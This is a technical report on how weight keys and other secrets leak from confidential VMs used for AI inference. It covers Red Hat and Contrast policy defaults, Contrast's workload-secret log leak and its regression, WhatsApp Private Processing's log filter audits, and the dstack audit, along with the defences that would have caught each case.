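Owners who don't write their own policy depend on the default, which Red Hat has changed more than once.

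Version 1.9 of OpenShift sandboxed containers (OSC) added a default policy that blocked ExecProcessRequest. Red Hat's bug report *OSC 1.9.0* says the software failed to apply this default if the owner supplied initdata without a policy. This stopped the pod from starting but did not expose any data.

In version 1.10 the default policy was apparently weaker. Red Hat's *Update kata-agent policy docs for CoCo* changed the documentation to describe it as "permissive" and recommend that users deny log reads, exec and policy changes. Red Hat's *Deploying confidential containers on Azure* advised against using the default in production. It is unclear how a default that blocked exec in one version became permissive in the next.

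Red Hat then set out to reverse this for version 1.11. Its *Implement 'Secure by Default' Kata Agent Policy for all CoCo Deployments* describes the existing default as "allow-all" and warns that users could unknowingly leave exec enabled in production. The new default had to block both exec and logs, automated tests had to confirm this, and Red Hat marked the work as done. Its announcement of 1.11 confirms that the new policy blocks `oc exec` and adds that developers can enable a debug mode with an annotation.

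The manual for version 1.12 contradicts itself. It describes the guest images as containing a "default restrictive" policy, and a note on GPU pods states that the built-in policy disables exec and logs, but the configuration chapter warns about the "default permissive" policy. This warning is probably left over from 1.10, since everything else points to a restrictive default. The announcement of 1.13 mentions no change.

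Current Red Hat releases therefore very likely block exec and log reads unless somebody overrides the policy. An owner can check this by starting a pod without its own policy and trying both commands.

The manual's examples make it easy to override the policy by accident. Its attestation test involves logging in to a pod with `oc exec`, which the manual's sample policy forbids. The sample GPU pod comes with a permissive policy so that readers can check the pod's output. That pod can't receive keys because it has no address for a key broker, but a team that copies its annotation into a real deployment also copies the permissive policy.

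Contrast 1.26 prohibits additional processes in a container, which rules out exec. Edgeless Systems' *Hardening*, written for version 1.15, explains that the host can read container logs by default so that normal Kubernetes debugging works, and that the application is responsible for keeping secrets out of them. An owner can block log access by changing one setting to deny ReadStreamRequest and regenerating the policy. Edgeless Systems' guarantees for version 1.26 don't include hiding logs from the host, so owners should assume that the host can still read them unless they change the setting.

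### Does denying log reads still stall the container?

Hiding the logs used to risk freezing the container. Edgeless Systems' *Security Considerations* for Contrast 1.1 warned that if the policy denied ReadStreamRequest, the Kata agent stopped reading the container's output and the pipes filled up.

A program that writes to a full pipe normally has to wait until something empties it. On Linux a pipe usually holds 64 KiB. An inference server that logs one 200-byte line per request would fill an unread pipe after about 330 requests and then hang, even though it had passed its first tests. Edgeless Systems advised users who had to hide their logs to redirect all output to `/dev/null`, a special file that discards its input, which left the owner without logs too.

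Edgeless Systems had removed the warning by version 1.9 and presented denying log reads as an ordinary setting, as does the documentation for 1.15. Red Hat made denying log reads the default in 1.11. The problem is probably gone from current releases, though neither company explains what changed. Teams on an older version can test for it by denying log reads and having a container print more than 64 KiB.

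### Debugging a pod that nobody can enter

Blocking logs and exec also denies them to the people who have to fix the software. Red Hat's debugging guide distinguishes between the cluster administrator, whom the design doesn't trust, and the developer who owns the workload and may need to inspect it. Some bugs appear only in production with real data, so testing elsewhere isn't always enough. The guide suggests four debugging approaches, several of which use a sidecar, an additional container in the same pod.

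| Approach | What it exposes | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the pod with a relaxed policy | Everything the copy prints | The host and cluster administrators |
| A sidecar that sends redacted logs to an outside server | Whatever the redaction misses | The people who run the log server |
| A sidecar with an SSH server for remote login | Potentially everything the workload holds, including the weight key and weights | Anyone with the private SSH key |
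| A debug image for the whole VM | The entire guest | Anyone with the private SSH key |

The developer can start a relaxed copy of the pod, whose policy allows log reads but still blocks exec. This requires no changes to the program, but it helps only if the bug occurs again in the copy. The copy has different initdata, so a correctly configured broker will not give it the production key. The owner could approve the new policy, but a test model with its own key is safer. Red Hat also mentions running the copy as an ordinary Kata pod, without a TEE. The host can then read all of the copy's memory, so it should not be given the real weights.

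**Redacted logs.** The sidecar collects log messages, removes sensitive parts and sends the rest to a server the owner trusts. The pod opens the connection itself, so the policy can still block log reads and exec. The owner has to add the sidecar to the manifest, and the policy has to permit it.

The owner builds an image for an **SSH sidecar**, a container running an SSH server that accepts one particular key. Developers log in with that key, and the host forwards the traffic but can't read it. The policy must prevent the host from adding its own key, so Red Hat's example blocks the host from copying files to paths that contain "ssh" or similar names. The example also restricts which images may run in the pod, although it identifies one of them by a movable version tag instead of a hash.

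Red Hat published the private key for its example image in the guide so that readers could try the image. Anyone who deploys it unchanged gives access to every reader of the guide who can reach the port. Building the image also creates the server's identity key, so anyone who can download the image can extract that key and impersonate the pod when a developer connects.

A debug VM image gives developers access to the virtual machine around the containers, where they can attach a debugger or read the system journal. Red Hat recommends connecting from another confidential pod, so that the host can't steal the private SSH key. Up to version 1.8, administrators selected the debug image for the whole cluster, and every new confidential pod used it until they changed the setting back. Since 1.9, they can choose it for a single pod.

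A debug image has a different measurement, so the broker releases the weight key to it only if the owner has approved the image. None of these approaches uses the processor's own debug mode, which can give the host access to the guest's memory.

With SSH access, the protection of the weights comes down to how well a few people look after their private keys.

The design slides on Confidential Containers propose a more thorough solution. The host could still create and destroy pods, but logs, exec and most other requests would use a separate encrypted channel to the workload's owner. Developers could use the familiar commands with a second set of credentials. The slides leave some questions open, such as who would divide a manifest into the host's part and the owner's part. Red Hat's 2025 guide doesn't list such a channel among its options.

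### Fetching the key inside the guest

Keeping the weight key from the host means leaving it out of the manifest and having the guest request it after attestation. NVIDIA lists several Confidential Containers features that work this way, including sealed secrets and direct requests by the workload.

A sealed secret looks like an ordinary Kubernetes Secret but doesn't contain a readable value. Confidential Containers' *Sealed Secrets* describes two types. A vault secret points to a key that the broker holds. An envelope secret contains the encrypted key, which the guest has a key management service decrypt. In both cases the host can store and pass on the sealed secret without learning the key. Software inside the guest recognises the sealed secret, completes the attestation and replaces the secret with the real value.

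In the example manifest, the owner could replace the contents of `model-secrets` with a sealed secret and leave the rest unchanged. This would also avoid Contrast's problem with policies, because a policy generated from these files could contain only the sealed version.

The program would still receive the key as an environment variable. Other processes could find it in `/proc`, child processes would inherit it, and an error report could include it. Red Hat's disk example has this weakness because it puts the passphrase from a sealed secret into an environment variable. Confidential Containers can also deliver a sealed secret as a file. This avoids automatic inheritance, but any process with permission to read the file can still get the key.

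With a small change, a program can instead request the key directly when it needs it. Confidential Containers provides a service at a local network address inside the pod. The program requests a secret by name, and the service obtains it from the broker after attestation. The program can then keep the key in its own memory, decrypt the weights and overwrite the key, so that the key never appears in an environment variable or a file.

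The containers in a pod share a local network, so they can all reach this service. A logging or SSH sidecar could request the weight key just as the inference server does. The owner therefore has to review every image in the pod as carefully as the inference server's.

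## A secret printed at the default log level: Contrast

A program that fetches its secret after attestation can still print it. Contrast did this until May 2025, and again in later versions until August. With default settings, each pod wrote a secret at startup to a log that the host could read.

This was a workload secret, which an attested program can use to derive disk keys or obtain further credentials. It could unlock a disk that held weights or weight keys, though it was not itself a weight key.

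### The Coordinator, the initializer and the log line

Edgeless Systems' *Secrets & recovery* describes how the Coordinator, Contrast's attestation service, creates workload secrets. When the owner first configures the Coordinator, it generates a random secret seed. It computes each workload's secret from this seed and the workload's ID. The same seed and ID always give the same secret, so a pod can restart and still open the disk it encrypted earlier.

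The initializer is a helper container that Contrast adds to each pod and runs before the application. It attests the pod to the Coordinator, receives certificates and the workload secret, and stores them where the application can read them. If the owner requests encrypted storage, the initializer also derives a disk key from the secret and sets up the volume with LUKS.

The security company Miggo compared the source code before and after the first fix and traced the leak to one line in the initializer:

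```
log.Info("Requesting cert", "response", resp)
```

Here `resp` is the Coordinator's whole response. The message suggests the developer was interested in the certificates, but the response also contained the workload secret, which the line doesn't mention. Reyes (2024), in *Keeping Secrets Out of Logs*, calls objects like this "kitchen sinks" and notes that reviewers easily miss them.

Programs usually label each log message with a level, such as debug, info, warn or error, and print only messages at or above a chosen level. The initializer's default level was info, so it logged the secret for any owner who kept that setting.

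The fix replaced the line with a debug message that prints three named fields, all certificates. Naming the fields mattered more than lowering the log level, because a debug message containing the whole response would still have leaked the secret whenever somebody turned on debug logging to investigate a problem.

### Who could read it

OSV's *Contrast workload secrets leak to logs on INFO level* (2025), a public copy of the first advisory, lists four parties who were supposed to have access to the secret:

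- the Coordinator, which can derive every workload's secret
- the initializer, which receives only its own workload's secret
- the holder of the seed, who can also derive all of them
- the workload owner, who can obtain secrets by updating Contrast's manifest.

Because the secret was logged, Kubernetes users with "get" or "list" permission for pod logs could also read it, as could anyone with access to the log storage, notably the cloud provider.

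The advisory rates the flaw 7.3 out of 10, or "high". An attacker needed some access to the cluster, but no special skill and no help from a user.

Applications that didn't use their workload secret, either directly or for encrypted storage, were unaffected. These include applications designed to hide data from the workload owner, which can't use a workload secret because the owner can obtain it. This log line also would not have leaked a weight key that a pod fetched from a separate broker and kept only in memory.

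Until they could upgrade, users could set the initializer's log level to "warn" and regenerate the policy. This probably didn't protect against a hostile host, because the host could leave out the environment variable that set the level, and the initializer would then print the secret again.

### From the secret to the disk and the Vault

The cloud provider stored the encrypted volume as well as the log. With the secret from the log, it could derive the disk key and decrypt a copy of the volume on its own machine, without passing attestation. If the inference server cached decrypted weights on that volume, the provider could read them.

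The Vault integration could expose more. HashiCorp's Vault stores keys and passwords and gives them to authorised programs. An owner can keep weight keys in Vault, or in its open-source fork OpenBao, running in a Contrast pod. The data is then encrypted twice, by LUKS on the disk and by Vault's own encryption, known as a seal. When Vault restarts, the Coordinator helps it remove the seal only after checking the pod's certificate.

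Edgeless Systems' *Vault* describes the disk encryption as mainly a convenience and the seal as the real protection. The leaked secret decrypts the disk, but it is less clear whether it also breaks the seal. The documentation doesn't specify whether the Coordinator derives the unsealing key from the workload secret or separately from the seed.

Edgeless Systems told users that both the encrypted storage and the Vault integration "need to be considered compromised", according to Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-vxg3-w9rv-rhr2 github.com/edgelesssys/contrast* (2025), a copy of the second advisory. An owner who kept weight keys in that Vault should therefore replace all of them.

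### The fix that missed the main branch

Edgeless Systems published the first advisory on 28 May 2025 and the second on 28 August.

| Contrast version | Secret in the log by default? |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.8.0 | Yes |
| 1.8.1 | No; first fix, May 2025 |
| 1.9.0 to 1.12.1 | Yes |
| 1.12.2 and 1.13.0 | No; second fix, August 2025 |

Software projects often make small corrections to a published version on a separate branch of the code, while work on the next version continues on the main branch. The developers released the first fix in 1.8.1 but never copied it to the main branch. They built 1.9.0 from that branch, so the new version still contained the old line.

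A user who installed 1.8.1 because of the advisory and later upgraded as usual got the leak back. An automated scanner would probably not have warned them. OSV's record of the first advisory marks only versions before 1.8.1 as vulnerable, so a scanner that relied on it would have reported 1.9.0 as safe for the three months until the second advisory.

### Why an upgrade doesn't undo the leak

An upgrade stops new leaks, but the old log lines still contain the secret. That secret still works because workload secrets stay the same when the owner updates the manifest or recovers the Coordinator. The new initializer therefore receives the same secret that the old one printed.

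The first advisory gave only the log-level workaround and didn't tell users to replace anything. The second requires users to initialise Contrast from scratch, which creates a new seed and new workload secrets.

The new secrets can't open the old volumes, so the owner has to copy the data out before the reset. Afterward, the owner creates new volumes, sets up Vault again and replaces the keys and passwords that were in it. If these included weight keys, the owner also has to encrypt the weights again. Deleting the logs is sensible too, though the owner can't check that a cloud provider has deleted every copy.

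As with a leaked weight key, none of this protects copies of the disk that somebody made before the reset.

### Credentials in other machine-learning logs

Trend Micro published an earlier example in 2023. In *Uncovering Silent Threats in Azure Machine Learning Service*, Surana examined the virtual machines that Microsoft's service provides for developing models. When one of these machines started, it connected to shared storage using a command that contained the storage account's access key. A startup log recorded the command. The system's authorisation log also recorded it, because it ran with administrator rights.

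Surana reported this, and Microsoft masked the key. While checking how the fix worked, he found the same key in plaintext in the configuration files of two background programs. He also found users' login tokens in the log of a web server, which recorded web addresses that contained the tokens. Microsoft has since fixed all these problems. The storage account held models as well as datasets and notebooks, so someone with the key could have taken a model directly.

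Inference servers face a similar risk when they receive secrets as start-up arguments. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* shows that vLLM, a widely used inference server, accepts its API key this way. Any code that prints the arguments for troubleshooting would print the key too. Before version 2.43.0, Ray, a framework that spreads AI workloads over many machines, logged a database password if the user passed it as an argument, according to *CVE-2025-1979* (2025), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. Secrets can also leak without being logged. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, describes a status address on the inference server SGLang that returned API keys.

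The closest parallel to Contrast is Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building AI applications. Red Hat (2026) reported in January that Llama Stack printed a database password at the info level during startup, and anyone with access to the pod's logs could read it. OSV's *Llama Stack exposes secret in initialization log* (2026) rates this flaw only 3.2. The programming mistake is almost the same, but Contrast's secret works offline on a copied disk, while a database password is useful only to someone who can reach the database, and the owner can change it.

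### More copies, kept for longer

Most companies send their logs through a telemetry pipeline, a series of programs that collect, store and analyse them. Red Hat's *Authorization header and full chat payloads logged at hard-coded DEBUG default* (2026) traces the route that logs took from a gateway that handles requests for AI models. The gateway printed users' login tokens and entire chats. On OpenShift, this output went to the machine's system journal and then to the cluster's central logging system. Each stage can keep its own copy, and the central system may have backups.

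Contrast's initializer also printed the secret every time it started. If a service ran ten copies of a pod under one workload ID and restarted them weekly, after twelve weeks the logs would contain the same secret 120 times, not counting any copies the pipeline made.

Secrets can also leak through error-monitoring services. In Reyes's example, the programmer deliberately avoids logging an error, but the monitoring tool sends the program's local variables, including a database password, to its own dashboard. People also share logs by hand. Surana found a public GitHub issue in which someone requested log files from the same directory where he had found the storage key.

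The risk of keeping logs for a long time depends on the secret. The login tokens Surana found lasted about 90 minutes on average, so they would be useless in a month-old log. Red Hat warns that logs may outlive the gateway's tokens as well. A workload secret doesn't expire, so a log from last year is as dangerous as one from today if the attacker has a copy of the disk.

### Which defences would have caught it

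Pattern-based redaction searches log data for suspicious names or formats and blanks out the values. It is easy to add to existing software, but someone has to think of every pattern in advance. Llama Stack's filter looked for "api_key", "api_token", "password" and "secret" in the names of settings. It missed a login token in a setting called "token" until *fix(security): redact JWT tokens in server logs* (Higgins) added that word. The database password leaked even though "password" was already on the list, apparently because the code that printed it never used the filter.

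Such a filter could also have missed the secret in Contrast's log line. Contrast logged the whole object under the name "response", so a filter that checked only that name would have found nothing. One that searched inside the object might have caught the secret by its field name, but the value would have looked like any other random data.

A value with a secret type prints as "[redacted]" unless the programmer explicitly asks for its contents. This protects against careless logging anywhere in the program, including in code not yet written. Introducing the type takes work. Han had to edit 53 files in *fix*, a code change for Llama Stack, to give API keys and passwords a secret type.

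The type would have stopped Contrast's leak only if the response object already used it. If the initializer had converted the secret after receiving the response, the log line would still have printed the original. Contrast is written in Go, whose standard logging library lets programmers define how a type appears in logs. Arcjet's *How do you redact sensitive data from Go logs?* recommends listing the fields that may appear, so that new fields stay hidden until somebody adds them to the list. Contrast's programmers would have to define that list on the response object's type, because the library doesn't check whether each field inside an object has its own logging rules.

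Automated code analysis can also trace whether secrets reach log calls. The Kubernetes project adopted such analysis after a 2019 audit found login tokens in its logs. Kubernetes' *Defend Against Logging Secrets via Static Analysis* (2020) describes a roughly five-minute check that rejects code changes in which a labelled secret reaches a log. Such a check could have flagged Contrast's line if someone had labelled the secret field.

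The most direct defence is to run the software with a known secret and search its logs for that value. For Contrast, a test could start a pod with default settings, read the workload secret from the file where the initializer stores it, and search the log for it. The test would also have to search for encoded versions, since Go can print the same bytes as decimal numbers, hexadecimal or base64. Such a test would very likely have caught this fault, because the leak occurred at every normal start. It would miss a leak that occurs only after a rare error, unless it triggered that error.

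Any of these defences could have missed the fault's return if the developers had added it only to the 1.8 branch, along with the fix, because version 1.9.0 would then have lacked both. A log test run on every finished release, from any branch, would have caught the fault both times.

After the second leak, Edgeless Systems began defining a process for handling advisories that should prevent such regressions, but the advisory doesn't mention a test. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Edgelesssys/Contrast package*, which runs into 2026, lists no third leak of this kind. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the list also omits the second leak.

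## Filtering the logs that leave a confidential VM: WhatsApp Private Processing

In WhatsApp's AI service, a program inside the confidential VM checks each log line and lets out only those that somebody has approved. The people who run a VM need some logs to see why it fails, but if it sends out all of them, a single line can expose a secret, as happened with Contrast.

### The service and its audits

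WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its parent company, Meta, can't read them. Users may want a language model to summarise their unread messages, but a phone may not be powerful enough to run one. WhatsApp's Private Processing service therefore lets the phone send the messages to confidential VMs in Meta's data centres. These VMs run on AMD SEV-SNP processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. One of them, the Orchestrator, receives the request and passes it to other VMs that run the models.

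Two security companies audited the service in 2025. Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group spent 115 person-days on it and reported 21 findings. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 findings from a review by Trail of Bits, 8 of them high-severity. Meta fully fixed 16 findings from each audit. Trail of Bits did not review the log filter, so what outsiders have published about the filter's flaws comes from NCC Group.

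Both audits were about protecting users' messages, not model weights. Meta owns the models and runs the machines, so it has little reason to hide the weights from the host. At the time of NCC Group's review, Llama 3 8B Instruct, which anyone can download, wrote the summaries, and only the model that checked them was private to Meta. But if a key for decrypting weights were printed inside such a VM, it would go through the same filter as a chat message.

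### How a log line gets out

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), which the company last updated in October 2026, describes the path of an ordinary text log:

1. A program in the VM prints a message, and the Linux logging service rsyslog receives it.
2. rsyslog saves the complete message in a file inside the VM.
3. It also hands the message to an export program, which looks up the rules for the service that wrote it.
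4. The export program drops the message unless a rule explicitly allows it.
5. If a rule allows the message, the export program sends it to a gateway outside the VM, which forwards it to Meta's logging system.

When NCC Group examined the filter, programmers could allow a message in two ways. They could add a regular expression describing the permitted text to a configuration file (an allowed pattern), or put a short string in the log statement to mark it as safe (an allowed tag). The export program looks for the tag, removes it and sends the rest of the line. Meta recommended tags in its internal instructions because a separate list of patterns can stop matching the messages in the code.

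The filter's rules are part of the VM's image, so the measurement covers them. If a host loosened them, the measurement would change and phones would refuse to connect. This makes the filter harder for the host to weaken than a log level set through an environment variable, which the host may be able to remove.

A tag doesn't guarantee that a line is harmless, because the program may insert values into the approved message. Suppose the program that loads a model uses the tag `[LOADER_ALLOWED]`:

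| Log line | Does it leave the VM? |
|---|---|
| `model loaded in 41 s` | No, it has no tag |
| `[LOADER_ALLOWED] model loaded in 41 s` | Yes |
| `[LOADER_ALLOWED] key=` and the weight key in hexadecimal | Yes |
| `[LOADER_ALLOWED] key=` and the weight key as raw bytes | Almost never, since a fix in April 2025 |

The filter would have stopped Contrast's log line unless someone had tagged it. It also stops messages from outside libraries, whose authors don't know about the tags. For approved lines, a narrow pattern is safer than a tag. For example, a pattern that allows only digits between "loaded in" and "s" would not let a key through.

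Logs leave the VM without restriction during what Meta calls the setup phase, before the filter applies. This phase lasts until the VM has generated a TLS key pair and linked it to its attestation report, and the VM can't re-enter the phase. This is reasonable for chat messages, because no phone can send any until the phase ends. But a VM that loads an encrypted model needs the weight key during startup, so an owner who copies Meta's design should make sure that the filter is running before the VM asks the broker for the key.

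A key could also end up in the unfiltered log files inside the VM. The host can't read these files, but an intruder in the guest might. Hess and colleagues, commenting on Meta's plan to run applications in containers inside the VM, warned that storing logs without redaction, deletion rules or access controls would give an attacker more data to steal.

Meta has disabled SSH and console access in production, so its engineers can't log in and read these files. They instead use a diagnostic service that offers a small set of commands and limits how often some of them can run. Its crash reports leave out stack frames that it can't match to known code, because these might contain user data.

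### Non-ASCII text and tags inside other tags

Meta's design required the filter to drop any line containing non-ASCII characters. ASCII covers unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation. Meta reasoned that other characters might mean a programmer had not written the text, and so it might contain data that should stay inside the VM.

Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the filter's code never checked for this, so a tagged line could leave the VM no matter what characters it contained. They rated the flaw as low risk, and by 17 April 2025 Meta had changed the code to drop such lines.

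The check catches a chat message in Arabic or one with an emoji, but not one in plain English. A 32-byte weight key printed as raw bytes would almost certainly fail the check, because each random byte has a one in two chance of falling within the ASCII range, and all 32 would do so only about once in 4.3 billion keys. But programs usually print keys in hexadecimal or base64, which use only ASCII characters, so those keys would pass.

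The filter's other flaw was that it accepted a tag anywhere in a line, even as part of a longer word. If programmers marked safe lines with `ALLOWED_TAG` and unsafe ones with `DEFINITELY_NOT_ALLOWED_TAG`, the filter would find the first string inside the second and let the unsafe line out.

This could not happen with the tags Meta was using, because they all had the form `[XYZ_SERVICE_ALLOWED]`, and the opening bracket prevents a match inside a longer tag. But neither the code nor the documentation required brackets, so a programmer could have added an unsafe tag later. NCC Group classed the problem as informational. Meta documented the format and made the filter check at startup that every tag consists of letters, digits and underscores in square brackets.

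NCC Group had also suggested giving the tag a fixed position in the line, but Meta's fix, as the audit describes it, covers only the format. If a program logs outside text that contains a valid tag, the filter probably still can't distinguish that tag from one the programmer added. Requiring the tag to be at the start of the line would solve most of this problem.

### Predefined fields instead of free text

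Filtering free text is difficult because a secret can appear anywhere in it. The alternative is a structured log, whose fields programmers define in advance, and Meta uses these too. Its example contains a request ID, an operation, an error type and an error trace. The application removes sensitive values from each field before it sends the record, and Meta describes redacting error traces as the main purpose of this step.

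Apple has stricter rules for Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute Security Guide* (2024), production nodes have no remote shell and can send out only predefined, structured logs and metrics. Meta's production VMs also have no remote shell, but they export free text if a rule allows it.

Apple's approach has a clear advantage for protecting a weight key, because a field that holds a duration or an error code has no space for 32 random bytes, even if a programmer makes a mistake elsewhere. The advantage disappears if one of the predefined fields can hold arbitrary text, such as an error message or a list of settings. In normal operation, an inference server could get by with the model's name and a few numeric fields, such as the loading time and the number of requests. Unexpected failures would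 be harder to debug, because developers can't define fields in advance for problems they haven't anticipated.

Numeric service counters are the one kind of data that Meta exports without filtering inside the VM. Meta considers them safe because they contain only numbers, and service owners review which counters leave. A key is also a number, but a 256-bit key doesn't fit into an ordinary 64-bit counter, so a key is very unlikely to leak this way by accident, though hostile code could still send one out in pieces.

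### The private TLS key in a file

A phone connecting to Private Processing receives a TLS certificate that contains the VM's attestation report. The VM proves that the certificate belongs to it by using the matching private key, so anyone who copied this key could impersonate the VM.

Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the program generating the key wrote it unencrypted to a file inside the VM. They rated the possible impact as high but the overall risk as low, because an attacker would first have to break into the VM and the researchers knew of no way to get the key out. The main service originally ran as root, so a flaw in it could have given an attacker broad access. Meta later moved the service into a container inside the VM.

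The VM generated a new key every 5 minutes, but each certificate was valid for a year, so a thief could have tried to use a stolen key long after the VM had stopped using it. Meta cut the certificates' validity to 10 minutes.

Trail of Bits found a related problem in the attestation report. The report contained nothing specific to the connection, so an attacker with a stolen key could have reused the same report with many phones. Meta now includes a random value from the phone in each report.

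A key in a file can also reach a log without any program deliberately printing it. At startup, a script copied settings from a disk that the host supplied. Hess and colleagues found that the script followed symbolic links (files that point to other files). A hostile host could have used such a link to make the script copy a private key to a place where it might end up in the logs. They rated the finding informational, and Meta changed the script to stop it following unsafe links.

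For the file itself, NCC Group recommended a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that stores keys in many computers. It would run in a separate part of the TEE, isolated from both the host and the ordinary guest. The guest could use it to sign data with the private key but could not read the key. NCC Group also recommended kernel options that clear freed memory.

Meta accepted the risk. It argued that the key was short-lived and existed only in memory, and that the VM's whole storage area was encrypted. After the review, it shortened the key's life further by tying each certificate to a random value from the client. The 2026 version of its overview describes a new key pair for every connection request. Meta also said it planned to look into isolating the key from the guest in the longer term.

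This answer works well for a TLS key but poorly for a weight key. Encrypted storage and memory would keep either key from the host, but an intruder who gets into the guest could steal it. Phones soon stop accepting a stolen TLS key, whereas a stolen weight key still decrypts old copies of the encrypted file even after the owner replaces the key. A plaintext file containing a weight key would therefore deserve a higher rating than NCC Group gave the TLS key.

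NCC Group's recommendation would help more, but it would need adapting for model weights. A TLS connection only needs the key for signing, which a TPM can do without revealing the key. With a weight key, the isolated module would have to decrypt the whole model. TPMs are designed for small amounts of data, so the owner would probably need a faster, purpose-built module. The guest would still receive the plaintext weights, but an intruder would have to get the weights themselves out of the VM, not just a short key.

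### Environment variables supplied by the host

The disk from the host also contained a file of environment variables, with settings such as port numbers. Meta kept these out of the measured image because they include internal network details that can change quickly. Both audits criticised the file but rated the danger very differently.

NCC Group treated it as a low risk, since the host could change network settings without attestation revealing the change. Trail of Bits rated it high. On Linux, the variable `LD_PRELOAD` makes a program load additional code when it starts. A hostile host could have set this variable and supplied the code on the same disk. The code would then have run inside the VM with root privileges.

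Attestation would still have passed, because the measurement didn't cover the disk. Hess and colleagues describe a scenario in which a Meta engineer uses the flaw to replace the main service with an altered copy that sends users' data out through the logs. The service that read the unsafe variables also set up the tunnel for exporting logs.

A log filter offers little protection against hostile code with root privileges, which could add an approved tag to every line or bypass the export program. On a VM with an encrypted model, the code could read the weight key from memory. It could probably also request the key from the broker, because the request would come from a correctly attested VM.

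Meta fixed the flaw by accepting only variable names on a predefined list. Values can have at most 50 characters, all of them letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* recommends that software treat everything a TEE loads as potentially hostile unless the measurement covers it.

Checking characters doesn't make every setting safe, however. If a log level were on the list of permitted variables, the host could turn on detailed logging by setting it to "debug", which would pass Meta's check. The log level therefore belongs in the measured image.

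NCC Group also found a way for data to leave the VM without passing through the log filter. The host could attach a network card to the VM, and the guest would activate it automatically. The card received no IP address, but software in the VM could still have sent data through it. Meta changed the guest's device rules to prevent this.

### Genuine VMs that log too much

A log can also leak a secret if the secret is sent to the wrong VM. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe a future service that handles only public data and so logs every request in full. An attacker who controlled the network could redirect a phone's request to this service. The service would have a genuine attestation and approved software, but it would write the user's private messages to its log.

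Phones could not detect the switch at the time because they checked only that an approved VM had answered, not which type. Meta added a check of the approval's namespace, a label for the type of software. NCC Group considered the problem solved. Hess and colleagues agreed that the check removed the most serious part of the problem, but wanted clients to be able to demand a particular type of VM for each request. Meta says phones now accept only the namespace of the service that receives their requests.

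A key broker can have the same flaw. A company might approve one image for production and another, with detailed logs, for test models. The broker needs a separate list of approved measurements for each key, because with a single list for all keys, the test image can obtain the production weight key.

Old images raise a similar problem. When NCC Group began its review, phones accepted any image that had ever been approved. If Meta had fixed a logging fault in a new version, an attacker who controlled the host could have kept running the old one. Approvals now expire, and phones also check a list of withdrawn images. When Trail of Bits checked the fix, approvals for the VM image lasted about three weeks. The owner of a weight key has to remove the old measurement from the broker's policy as soon as a fixed version is running.

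A VM running the intended software version may still log more than its owner expects when something goes wrong. NCC Group warns that error handling and debug logging, especially in machine-learning frameworks, could write fragments of conversations to disk when a system is under stress. The auditors present this as a possible attack and don't report an actual case. During the review, Meta replaced its original inference software with vLLM, whose developers did not write its log messages with confidential VMs in mind.

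The export filter would keep such fragments inside the VM unless a rule allowed them out, but they could remain in the VM's files until it shuts down. A weight key could leak in the same way if the loading code passed it to the framework as a setting and the framework saved its settings after an error. Searching the logs for a known test key would have caught Contrast's leak, but it would catch this one only if the test also made the loading fail and searched the VM's own files.

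## Debug modes, guest agents and profilers left enabled: the dstack audit

A log filter doesn't help if the host can run commands in the guest or read its memory. Meta removed SSH and console access from its production VMs, but other confidential VMs have allowed similar access, some through debugging software in the guest. The processor and GPU also have debug modes, and inference servers have administrative endpoints.

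dstack is open-source software that runs ordinary containers in confidential VMs based on Intel TDX. The company Phala developed it, and Phala (2025) announced in September 2025 that the Linux Foundation would host the project. A developer describes the containers in a configuration file, and dstack starts a VM that requests its keys from dstack's own key broker, the KMS. One of these keys decrypts the VM's disk, and another decrypts the environment variables that the developer supplied.

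Two consultants examined parts of dstack between 26 May and 13 June 2025 for zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025). They reported 14 findings, one high-severity and seven medium. The high-severity finding was that dstack built the VM's firmware in a configuration that trusts the host. Phala switched to the configuration intended for an untrusted host and released its fixes in version 0.5.3. A separate flaw in the disk encryption lasted until version 0.5.4, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59054*.

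The audit was about dstack's own keys and anything else the VMs might hold. If an owner ran an inference server in such a VM, the VM would also hold the weight key and the plaintext weights.

### A guest agent that takes commands from the host

QEMU is a program that runs virtual machines on many Linux hosts. Its guest agent is an optional helper inside the VM that lets the host read and write files and run commands. This is convenient in an ordinary cloud, but in a confidential VM it gives the host the access that memory encryption is supposed to prevent. (dstack has a guest agent of its own, which handles attestation and is unrelated.)

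dstack comes with a production image and a development image, which adds SSH, editors and debugging tools. Both images start from a shared list of packages. QEMU's guest agent was on that list, so production VMs contained it too. The agent didn't run by default, but a rule in the guest would start it as soon as the host connected a certain virtual device.

The host could not connect the device when the VM started without changing the measurement, and could not connect it later because dstack's virtual hardware had no slot that accepted new devices while the VM was running. zkSecurity called the reliance on this missing slot brittle. If a later version added one, the host could wait until the VM had attested and received its keys, then start the agent without changing the measurement. The auditors rated the finding medium, and Phala removed the agent from the shared list.

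The production image also contained two programs that can provide login prompts on the VM's console. dstack's hardening script removed the related services but missed these programs. They weren't running, and zkSecurity knew of no direct way for the host to start them, but an attacker who combined them with another flaw could have gotten a root shell. Phala lists their removal among its fixes. The auditors also recommended recording why each package is in the image, and Phala published a document explaining its choices.

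Access controls inside the guest are a weak defence against debug modes, guest agents and profilers left enabled. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* advises developers to treat an enclave as a single trust zone, where a break-in to one component counts as a break-in to all.

### A startup script that the KMS never checked

A dstack configuration can include a script that runs in the guest before the containers start. The script runs as root, after the VM has received its keys, so it can read all of them.

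dstack adds a hash of the whole configuration to the measurement, and a changed script therefore produces a different measurement. But the KMS in the project's introductory test setup never compared that hash with an approved value. As with Contrast's workload secrets, the keys have to stay the same after an upgrade, and the test KMS ensured this by always returning the original ones, whatever the new configuration contained.

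A hostile host could have replaced the script in a deployed application and restarted the VM. The new script could then have sent the keys over the network or printed them. Printing would have been enough, because dstack let the host read container logs by default. Phala said it planned to turn off this access in production images.

zkSecurity rated the script problem medium and recommended that the default setup require a policy for upgrades. It also suggested limiting the script's privileges. Phala responded by extending the documentation, so an owner who turns the test setup into a production system apparently still has to add the policy. The KMS itself was mostly outside the audit, and zkSecurity recommended a separate review.

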